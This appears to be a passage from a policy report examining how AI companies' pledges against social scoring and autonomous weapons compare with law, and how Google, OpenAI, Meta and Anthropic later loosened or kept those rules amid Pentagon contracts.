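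So a city that ran the same model today would probably break the law, and so would a company that supplied it. Some doubt remains because the Commission's documents aren't fully consistent. Its 2026 report, which reviewed news of AI incidents, classed as high-risk an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefit for fraud and led to needless investigations and violations of their rights. The Commission was working from brief summaries, and the algorithm may have used more relevant data than Rotterdam's did. Still, a supplier would have an obvious reason to argue that its system is high-risk rather than banned, because a banned system must be withdrawn now, while a high-risk one has until December 2027 to comply, or until August 2030, according to Cooley, if it is meant for public authorities.

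Rotterdam paused the system in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) dates its end to 2023, after the journalists' investigation. Either way, the pressure came from auditors and reporters rather than from a supplier keeping a pledge.

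### Does a promise not to build it cost anything?

A sceptic would argue that a company gives up nothing and changes no products when it pledges not to build social scoring, much like a bottle-inspection firm that pledges not to build face recognition. Few Western clients ask for a product called social scoring, and the products they do ask for, such as credit scores and staff ratings, fall outside the definition.

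There was little demand for products called "social scoring". Lawmakers argued less over this ban than over the one on real-time biometric identification, according to *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era*. Companies usually lobby hard to protect products they sell, so the limited debate suggests that few of them expected to lose one.

But governments have repeatedly wanted what amounts to social scoring under other names. Poland profiled unemployed people to decide who should get which support, and abandoned the system after it was found unconstitutional. In the Netherlands, a court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a system for detecting fraud risks, was unlawful. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis from a privacy think tank, describes another Dutch system, in which the tax administration kept a register of fraud signals drawn from several sources. The data protection authority found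 that the register had no legal basis. These projects were backed by public money, and Lighthouse Reports counts Rotterdam as one of many European cities turning to algorithms for similar decisions.

Clients' ordinary requests fall outside the definition, but only if the vendor leaves out unrelated data and the client keeps the consequences proportionate. Rotterdam wanted its model to include people's hobbies and mental health history. A vendor that complied with the ban would have to refuse, and would then be selling a different product. Under the guidelines, the supplier and the user also have to show a regulator what data they used and why any bad treatment was justified. That is a burden for a company that sells fraud detection, even if it has never thought of its product as social scoring.

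The sceptic is wrong about a ban that follows the EU's definition, but the argument is stronger against companies' own pledges. A company that writes and interprets its own rule can classify a fraud model as fraud prevention and keep building it. IBM withdrew its face recognition products, but there is no well-known case of a company withdrawing a product because of its social-scoring pledge.

A requirement to test for bias may do more than a ban on social scoring. Wipro requires bias tests across demographic groups for any AI system that influences decisions about people, and forbids deployment until developers have fixed any material bias. If staff follow that rule, they would catch a model like Rotterdam's without having to decide whether it counts as social scoring.

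### Separating the pledge from the law

In the EU, nobody can now measure what a pledge against social scoring adds for products that the law already bans. Researchers can no longer find out by comparing a company that made the pledge with a similar one that didn't, because the same ban has applied to both since February 2025. If Microsoft doesn't sell a trustworthiness score to a French town, the reason could be its code of conduct, the AI Act or the lack of a buyer, and its conduct would look the same in all three cases.

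Looking at the years before the ban helps only a little in separating the effect of pledges from that of the law. In June 2021, EU data protection authorities publicly welcomed the proposal to ban social scoring, so any company that wrote a pledge after that could anticipate the law and may have been preparing to comply.

Weak enforcement of the law could leave more room for the pledge to matter, and enforcement has been slow. FPF dates the enforcement rules to August 2025 and the European Commission to August 2026, and in May 2026 the Commission said that countries were still choosing their authorities. FPF knew of no enforcement action over social scoring as of March 2026. Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has since finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). But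 a company's lawyers may block a risky product well before any inspection, because a fine of 7% of turnover is a serious threat even when it is unlikely. Weak enforcement reduces the law's effect by an unknown amount, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of the pledge.

Better evidence would have to come from companies refusing work that the law allows, as Google Cloud did when it turned down credit-scoring deals. Sales outside Europe could also provide evidence, but the Act covers foreign companies whose AI output is used in the EU, and a company that sells one product worldwide may follow the European rule everywhere. A clean test would need a supplier with no European business at stake that turned down a lawful scoring contract while its rivals bid for it.

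## Bans on autonomous lethal decisions

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Neither American law nor any treaty bans such weapons as a class, so a company that refuses to help build them is doing more than the law requires. The 128 countries in the UN's convention on conventional weapons did not agree to start drafting international rules until 21 November 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

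### From finding a target to attacking it

Suppose a drone attacks an enemy truck. The attack has five steps, and software can carry out any of them:

1. Find: a camera picks out a moving vehicle.
2. Identify: someone or something classifies it as an enemy truck.
3. Rank: the truck goes above or below other possible targets on a list.
4. Select: someone or something decides to attack that particular truck.
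5. Engage: the drone fires, or steers itself into the truck.

Most definitions depend on who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. Software may do everything else, including deciding when to fire. An order to attack any tank of a certain model is too general to count as an operator's selection, so a weapon that acts on it is autonomous. It is still autonomous if an operator watches and can call off the attack, but the directive calls that version "operator-supervised". People often say a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones and "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons without that supervision.

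Companies set different limits on autonomous lethal decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* in 2018. Six robot makers signed an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, in October 2022, and ANYbotics, one of the six, hosts it. Amodei set out Anthropic's position in February 2026. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the terms of the company's Pentagon agreement, which ThePrint quotes in *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026). A spokesperson gave Google's position in a statement included in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

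| Rule | What it rules out | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute pledge, 2018 | Lethal weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention | At selection, and at any earlier work on such weapons |
| Robot makers' letter, 2022 | Weapons on general-purpose robots | At fitting the weapon, whoever selects the target |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Weapons that take humans out of selecting and engaging entirely | At selection, if no human is left in the process |
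| OpenAI, 2026, as Altman described it | Force without "human responsibility" | At no particular step |
| Google, 2026 | Autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" | At no particular step |

Responsibility for an attack is different from deciding on it. A commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets, much as a commander is responsible for a minefield. Taken alone, then, Altman's phrase would allow a weapon that the 2018 pledge forbids. The robot makers' rule works differently, because it forbids a gun on a robot dog even if a soldier aims and fires it by remote control. (It would also have kept a signatory from building anything like the Taser drone that the police supplier Axon proposed the same year.)

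### Why Directive 3000.09 is not a ban

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets up an approval process but doesn't forbid any type of weapon.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, each time from three senior officials. Before formal development, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. Before the military puts the weapon into use, officials check the test results, the training and the legal review.

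The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of defensive system from this review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for anything else in cases of "urgent military need". The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control.

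The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Read strictly, it requires a person to approve every attack, but a looser reading lets a commander exercise the required judgement by studying a valley, concluding that only enemy vehicles are in it and sending in a weapon for an hour. The text fits the loose reading better, because it defines autonomous weapons as those that need no further operator input and then explains how to get them approved. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving this ambiguous and concluded that the directive facilitates the continued development of autonomous weapons. The vagueness probably has diplomatic uses. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks.

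Congress may make the phrase more definite. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill from June 2026 that would write it into law. The bill would require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon records how it selected targets. Its one outright ban is on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

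The Pentagon wants autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a command devoted to them. A contract that only requires the client to follow the law and Pentagon policy therefore does not rule out these weapons, so a supplier that wants a ban has to write its own.

### Cases that test the line

If software ranks targets for an officer to approve and proposes 180 an hour, the officer has 20 seconds for each. The directive would count the software as semi-autonomous, and not require senior review, as long as the officer keeps control over selection. But an officer who sees only the image and confidence score the software supplies has little basis for rejecting a target, and more time might not help much. Critics raised the problem of speed at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio,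 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

None of the five rules in the table sets a minimum time for approval or requires information from a second source, so a vendor could follow all of them and still sell the ranking software. Investigators could use the targeting records in the Senate draft to work out how often officers rejected a proposed target. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. Slower human decisions can also be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement, but the title is a reminder that soldiers also choose the wrong targets.

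Interceptors that shoot down drones are the easiest autonomous weapons to justify. A crew facing fifty incoming drones can't approve each shot, and the drones carry no people. The directive therefore exempts supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon also wants to buy such weapons faster. But an interceptor that mistakes a crewed helicopter for a drone will kill the crew. And a developer who has taught software to track and hit small flying objects has already built much of what an offensive weapon needs.

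The distinction between people and objects is weaker when there are people inside the objects. A weapon that destroys any tank of a given model targets a machine but also kills the crew. The 2018 pledge is ambiguous about such weapons. Its opening principle concerns "the decision to take a human life", which a company could read as covering only weapons that target people. But its description of the weapons refers to "targets" of any kind, and that wording forbids the anti-tank weapon too.

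The pledges disagree most about research to make autonomous weapons reliable. Signatories of the 2018 pledge promise not to take part in or support the "development" of these weapons, which includes making them reliable. But Anthropic offered to do such research with the Pentagon, which did not accept.

### What the signatories did next

The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced its pledge in Stockholm that July, with more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories. Many, such as University College London and the XPRIZE Foundation, had little to give up because they were never likely to manufacture weapons. The signatories who matter for judging the pledge are those who could later have supplied the military, such as Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI. The pledge appoints nobody to investigate breaches, so signatories who break it face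 only embarrassing questions from others.

The robot makers' letter came from companies with real products: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Clearpath had also signed the 2018 pledge. The companies promised not to arm "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help others do so (Fortune, 2022). They also said they would try to stop customers from adding weapons, though ZME Science observed that they had yet to work out how. They did not, however, object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

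Armed robots of this kind were certainly feasible. In an update less than two months after the letter, Michigan Tech (2022) described a video in which a drone delivers a robot dog with a machine gun on its back. The update attributes the robot to an unnamed Chinese company, so the video is evidence of demand and of other suppliers, not of a breach. The signatories might not have armed their robots even without the letter, because they hoped to sell them as "co-workers in industry and companions in our homes", and weapons would make them harder to market that way. This commercial interest makes the letter's own effect hard to detect.

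OpenAI moved toward weapons work in December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence company that makes drones and command software. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations to "detect, assess and respond to" aerial threats in real time. According to Quartz, the models would combine urgent data quickly and "reduce the burden on human operators". Detecting and assessing belong to the first three steps of an attack, but "respond" could mean anything from sounding an alarm to firing an interceptor.

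The companies presented the work as defensive, which is fair for drones. But the press release, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (ASDNews, 2024), also lists "legacy manned platforms" among the threats to American forces. Although the partnership was to focus on uncrewed aircraft, software also used against crewed aircraft would help kill people.

SpaceDaily's *OpenAI to partner with military defense tech company* (2024) notes that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use nearly a year earlier. This is some evidence that the ban had mattered, because OpenAI then took on work the ban would have excluded. But OpenAI may have already wanted military customers and removed the ban to get them, in which case the ban held only until it meant turning away business.

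### Four AI companies and one drone-swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. The contest is useful evidence because four AI companies with different positions on autonomous weapons all sought to take part. It had five phases over six months, moving from software to tests with real drones. The last phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination". A defence official said at the start that how people and machines worked together would affect the systems' "lethality", so the companies knew they were bidding for offensive work.

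SpaceX and xAI won a place with a joint bid. The Decoder reports that xAI was working across the full project, while OpenAI limited itself to voice control. Musk had promised in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. This project is hard to reconcile with that promise, though a breach isn't proven because a person might still select the swarm's targets. Despite the pledge, his companies entered a contest whose final phase ran through to the end of an attack.

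OpenAI was a partner in two winning bids. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the plans who said its technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have authority over targeting.

Anthropic bid as well and lost, but Bloomberg's reporters could not establish why. According to a person familiar with the bid, Anthropic proposed that Claude translate a commander's intent into instructions and coordinate the drones, without doing any autonomous targeting. The same person said Anthropic saw no conflict with its ban, because a human could still monitor and stop the system. That is a narrow reading of "fully autonomous", since Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous even if a human is watching and can stop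 it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their models away from targeting, so their restrictions may have changed which parts of the swarm they offered to build. The restrictions did not stop the swarm from having targeting software, because a partner or later contractor can add it. The finished weapon may then do everything the language-model company left out of its own work.

Google went furthest, winning a place in a Pentagon drone swarm contest and then withdrawing on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review, though Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". The work had a buyer, and Google could evidently compete for it. The public learned of the withdrawal only in late April, so Google did not withdraw for good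 publicity. Hundreds of its researchers signed a letter against classified military work that same week, too late to have caused the decision. In 2018, by contrast, a staff revolt helped end Google's work on Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage.

It is less clear that a pledge was the reason. Google had already dropped its own ban on weapons work, and the reported records don't connect the review to the promise Google DeepMind signed in 2018. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company preferred projects where its models were most effective. Several employees on the project were disappointed, which suggests that the team, at least, wanted to continue.

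The refusal was also narrow. By the end of April, Google had reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" and to have no veto over lawful operational decisions. Google distinguished between giving the military access to existing models and building special ones for it. The contest continued with OpenAI, Palantir and xAI among the participants, so the Pentagon did not need to find a replacement.

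### "Not yet" and "never"

Some companies refuse to build autonomous weapons because the technology isn't reliable enough, and others because they think the use is wrong however well the technology works. Both objections lead to the same refusal today, but the reliability objection weakens as models improve.

Amodei's objection is mostly about reliability. He writes that current frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". He also thinks such weapons may prove critical to national defence, so his objection is an argument for waiting. Fully autonomous weapons were one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

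Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 4 of every 100 attacks, and an autonomous weapon does so in 10. The reliability objection counts against the weapon. If better software cuts its errors to 2 in 100, the objection no longer applies, and anyone who relied on it alone has a reason to prefer the weapon to soldiers.

The 2018 pledge says that the decision to kill "should never be delegated to a machine". One of its reasons is moral. If a machine decides, the person blamed may not have made the decision, or there may be nobody to blame, even if the machine makes fewer errors than a soldier. The pledge also argues that these weapons would make killing easier and could start an arms race. Greater accuracy strengthens this concern because it may lead an army to attack more often. Suppose machines hit the wrong target in 2% of attacks and soldiers do so in 4%. An army that launches 300 attacks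 with machines, where it would have launched 100 with soldiers, hits 6 wrong targets instead of 4.

Defenders of the principle should admit that refusing the more accurate weapon would mean more dead bystanders if the number of attacks stayed the same. Critics can also reply that an army can still hold the commander who activated the weapon responsible. Whether that is fair probably depends on how well the commander could predict what the weapon would do. A commander has a much better idea of what it might hit in an empty stretch of sea than in a city.

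A reliability objection could still last a long time. Enemies use decoys and change their tactics, so a weapon that passed its tests may later fail in combat. The objection also gives the client a specific problem to fix. But Amodei's statement gives no figure for how reliable a weapon must be. Unless Anthropic publishes one, only Anthropic can say when its objection no longer applies, whereas outsiders can see whether Microsoft's condition for selling face recognition to police has been met.

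## What "non-negotiable" means when the company can rewrite the rule

A company that calls a restriction non-negotiable promises not to waive it for any client, but doesn't promise to keep it forever. In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 ban on weapons work altogether, so it could do that work for the Pentagon without granting an exception.

### Four degrees of firmness

Restrictions differ in who has to agree before a company can loosen them.

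| Kind of rule | Who can loosen it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletable | The company alone, at any time | Google's 2018 principles |
| With written exceptions | The company, for clients that fit the exception | Anthropic's usage policy |
| Needs outside consent | The company and somebody else together | A clause in a signed contract |
| Backed by law | Lawmakers or courts | The EU's ban on social scoring |

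A rule with written exceptions may last longer than an absolute one, even though it sounds weaker. If an important client wants something an absolute rule forbids, the company has to turn the client away or repeal the rule. Anthropic can instead make an exception for an intelligence agency and keep the rule for everyone else.

Requiring an outsider's consent to change a restriction protects it only if the outsider wants it to stay. When a vendor's contract restricts what an army can do, the army will happily agree to remove the restriction. The founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind were better placed to protect a ban. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that its technology would not be put to military use. Neither side published the terms. DeepMind is now the Google unit that builds the Gemini models, which Google supplies to the Pentagon. Demis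 Hassabis, the founder who could best have insisted on the promise, runs that unit for Google.

### What could hold a company to its words

American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. A company that advertised a ban on police sales while selling to the police might break this law, but it could avoid doing so by deleting the claim before it started selling to them.

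The FTC has been stricter about data that customers have already handed over. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, an educational publisher, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones. Customers who uploaded photographs to a service that promised never to use them for face recognition might have a similar complaint if the service later did so. Someone injured by a weapon has probably never been a customer of the company that supplied its software, so consumer law is of little help to them.

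Investors can sue over misleading statements too, but courts tend to treat ethics codes as aspirations. A US appeals court did so in 2017, when it rejected a shareholder suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of conduct.

Shareholders can also propose a vote, though most such votes at American companies are advisory. In 2025 some shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, asked for an independent audit of whether customers' military and surveillance uses of its products contributed to human rights harms. The board opposed the audit and cited Google's AI principles as one reason it was unnecessary, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google had removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from those principles that February. Two founders held most of Alphabet's votes, so other shareholders could not have passed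 the proposal without their support.

Corporate structure could do more. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and it created a trust that can elect board members. These directors have more freedom to turn down money. But the purpose is so broad that a director could cite it to justify either supplying an army or refusing to. A company that wanted a firmer ban could write it into its corporate charter, which directors generally can't amend without a shareholder vote.

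Of these devices, only a law binds a company whose owners and managers all want to drop the ban. A charter or contract can work if it gives a veto to someone who disagrees with them.

### Project Maven and the four exclusions

Google's case began when it supplied AI under contract for Project Maven, which analysed drone footage as part of the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Some resigned, though accounts of how many range from "several" in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) to "dozens" in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

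Google decided not to renew the contract, and chief executive Sundar Pichai published the AI principles on 7 June 2018. The decision on Maven came first, so the principles can't have caused it. The protest probably caused both. (Other contractors, Palantir among them, carried on the work.)

In the announcement, Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They included seven general objectives and four areas in which the company would not design or deploy AI:

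1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm.
2. Weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people.
3. Surveillance that breaches international norms.
4. Technologies built for purposes that go against generally recognised human rights and international law.

The ban on harmful technologies exempted cases where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, according to Defense One's *Google’s New Ethics Rules Forbid Using Its AI for Weapons*. The ban on weapons was firmer, but the words "principal purpose" still allowed a map or database that an army happens to use in an attack. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

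A later copy of Google's *AI Principles* ends the list of exclusions with the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Google thus publicly reserved the right to change the list.

### The work Google took and declined

Four months after publishing the principles, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* reports that Google said it withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI principles, and because parts of the contract required government certifications it didn't have.

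The second reason makes the case weaker evidence for the pledge, because Google could not have supplied everything the Pentagon wanted. The Pentagon also planned to give all of JEDI to one supplier, and Google was probably not the favourite. Edwards (2018) reports that Aileen Black, a Google executive, said the company was "heavily pursuing" government contracts that allowed several cloud suppliers. Still, Google said it refused partly because it could not check how the military would use its technology.

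In 2021 Google faced the same uncertainty and accepted the work. Project Nimbus supplies cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including the defence ministry and the security service Shin Bet. In an internal report obtained by The Intercept, written in January 2021, three months before Google won the contract alongside Amazon, Google's staff warned that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. They also warned that customers could use it for anything that didn't violate the laws that applied to them. The staff also estimated that a data centre for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

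Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy hired by Google, recommended withholding machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. By 2022, Google had made its full suite of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

The exclusions had not changed between JEDI and Nimbus, so if uncertainty about use was a good reason to refuse JEDI, it also applied to Nimbus. Google's own staff and consultant had told it as much. Google may still have avoided breaching the weapons clause, since it could argue that Nimbus was a general cloud contract and has long said that the contract isn't aimed at sensitive or classified military work on weapons or intelligence.

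Google can drop its public AI pledge at any time, but it would struggle to leave the Nimbus contract, which also limits what it can do if it later adopts stricter principles. Leaked documents show that Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products even if that use breaches their terms of service, according to a +972 Magazine investigation republished by The Wire. *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, published by Pearls and Irritations and based on the same investigation, adds that the prohibition still applies if the companies change their policies. A second internal Google report warned that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away". Google says its acceptable use policy applies to Nimbus, but its own staff noted that any conflict between the two sides' terms would be settled in the customer's favour.

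The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and divided its successor, JWCC, among four suppliers the following year. The Next Web reports that Google won a share of that $9 billion contract. Google bid for much the same kind of work under the same principles once several suppliers were allowed, which suggests that the principles were not the main obstacle to a JEDI bid in 2018.

The exclusions may have had more effect on whether Google built AI specifically for fighting. Nolan writes that the Maven protest made the company wary of any project to help the American defence industry. That wariness is hard to measure, and it came from the protest as well as the exclusions, but Google avoided work like Maven afterwards. The exclusions did much less to stop it from selling general cloud services to armies.

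### What Google deleted, and what it sold next

Google removed the list of exclusions on 4 February 2025, weeks into Donald Trump's second term (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). The company's explanation of the change keeps parts of the list in weaker form.

| What Google excluded in 2018 | What replaced it in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | A promise to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks |
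| Weapons and technologies meant to injure people | Nothing |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | Nothing |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights principles | A promise to "stay consistent with" those principles |

In *Responsible AI*, Google justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks, and that democracies needed to lead in a global competition. These reasons support working with democratic governments, but they don't explain why Google had to drop its ban on surveillance that violates international norms, since a democratic government could presumably do without such surveillance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called Google's remaining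 reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

Google also said it would consider whether a client needed specially built technology or could use what was widely available. The 2018 principles included a similar distinction among the factors for judging a project, but the four exclusions also applied then.

In July 2025, five months after the deletion, Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Intercept sued to obtain the paperwork. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with possible applications ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

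The old exclusions would not have ruled out a logistics tool, but a warfighting prototype might have breached the weapons clause, depending on what it did. Google had deleted the clause five months before it signed the contract, so nobody had to decide whether the work was a breach. Because of the gap, critics of the deletion had no particular contract to attack, and those who later objected to the contract could not point to a broken promise.

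Google could still refuse military work after it removed its weapons exclusion. A year later, in February 2026, it left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. So its staff either had other grounds for objecting or still judged projects by the old standard.

Two months later, on 27 April, Google and the Pentagon amended their contract to cover classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Researchers at the company were protesting against the deal at the time. The deal includes the "all lawful uses" term that the Pentagon was demanding from AI suppliers. In Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), a Google spokesperson defends the arrangement as "API access to our commercial models", meaning the Pentagon's software sends requests to models Google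 already sells.

Nolan reports that, under the agreement, the technology "is not intended for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons that people don't adequately oversee, and that the Pentagon should not put it to either use. Legal experts told her that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use that the government wants. Google promised in 2018 not to build certain things, but the 2026 agreement gives only Google's view of what its client should avoid and commits Google to help if the client lawfully does otherwise.

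By then Google had supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

Google (2026) still describes its work as guided by its AI principles. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned, recounts that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". That can be true only of the period since the February 2025 rewrite, or of some core that Hassabis thinks survived it. Google can honestly say that it follows its current principles, because they no longer ban weapons.

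### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic loosen their rules

OpenAI's usage policy barred "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company rewrote the policy without that phrase. The Intercept reported the omission two days later. OpenAI kept a ban on using its service to harm people or to develop weapons. It said the old wording had left unclear whether the policy allowed useful projects, such as its work with the Pentagon's research agency on securing open-source software.

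That is a fair criticism of a ban on all military use, which could stop an army hospital from summarising its records. But the narrower rule also allowed the drone-defence partnership with Anduril that December and the Pentagon contract in July 2025. OpenAI replaced a broad ban that was easy to check with one that requires somebody to decide when software becomes part of a weapon.

Meta had a different problem because anyone can download its Llama models. Its policy barred military and espionage uses, but on 4 November 2024 Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, use the models. The ban stayed in place for other military users.

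Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model for military purposes, a use Meta called unauthorised. The ban had evidently done more to deter American contractors, who worry about licences, than the Chinese army. This gave Meta a decent argument for the exception, but the exception also showed that Meta would decide which armies the ban applied to.

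In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting human trafficking or covert influence campaigns. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations for these agencies.

Anthropic's approach is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because it told readers both what it now allowed and what it still refused. But Anthropic chooses the agencies and judges whether the safeguards are good enough, so outsiders can't easily tell how far an exception extends in a particular contract. In 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen its remaining limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and lost its Pentagon business as a result. It had kept its rule for years while allowing exceptions, whereas Google's absolute ban was already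 gone when the Pentagon asked. Comparing two companies can't prove that exceptions make rules last longer, since Anthropic's leaders may have cared more about their rule.

### What deletion cost

A critic might argue that a rule has no effect if the company can delete it whenever it likes, because the company will keep the rule only while it agrees with it.

The best argument that a rule can constrain a company that is free to delete it is that deleting it is expensive. Suppose a ban costs a company $5 million in lost profit, and deleting it would cost $50 million through departing staff, distrustful customers and bad press. The company keeps the ban even if its managers no longer believe in it. If the lost profit grows to $100 million, they delete it. On this account, the rule constrains the company only until following it costs more than deleting it.

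Staff put heavy pressure on Google in 2018. The Maven letter was signed by 4,000 people, nearly 5% of Alphabet's workforce of roughly 85,000, and Google gave up the contract. In 2026, about 600 employees signed a letter against classified work before the deal became public. The Next Web reported that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The number of signatories later reached around 1,000, or about 0.5% of a workforce that had more than doubled. Google kept the contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

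Several people left. One Google director who resigned said management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Turner published his reasons for leaving in July. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October. Liguori had worked on routing electricity more efficiently and began to question her job when she learned of Nimbus (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

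Losing experienced researchers hurts an AI company, and more may have resigned than did so publicly. But Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which a current DeepMind employee said that people early in their careers could fill the vacancies. The resignations also came more than a year after Google deleted its exclusions, and the people leaving mostly objected to the contracts. The deletion itself, which involved no specific weapon or client, provoked much less resistance.

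OpenAI faced a stronger backlash in 2026 than in 2024. When it removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, the response was little more than critical articles. When it signed its classified Pentagon deal two years later, Nolan reports, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. A backlash can therefore still change a contract's terms, but this one didn't lead OpenAI to restore its old ban or give up the work.

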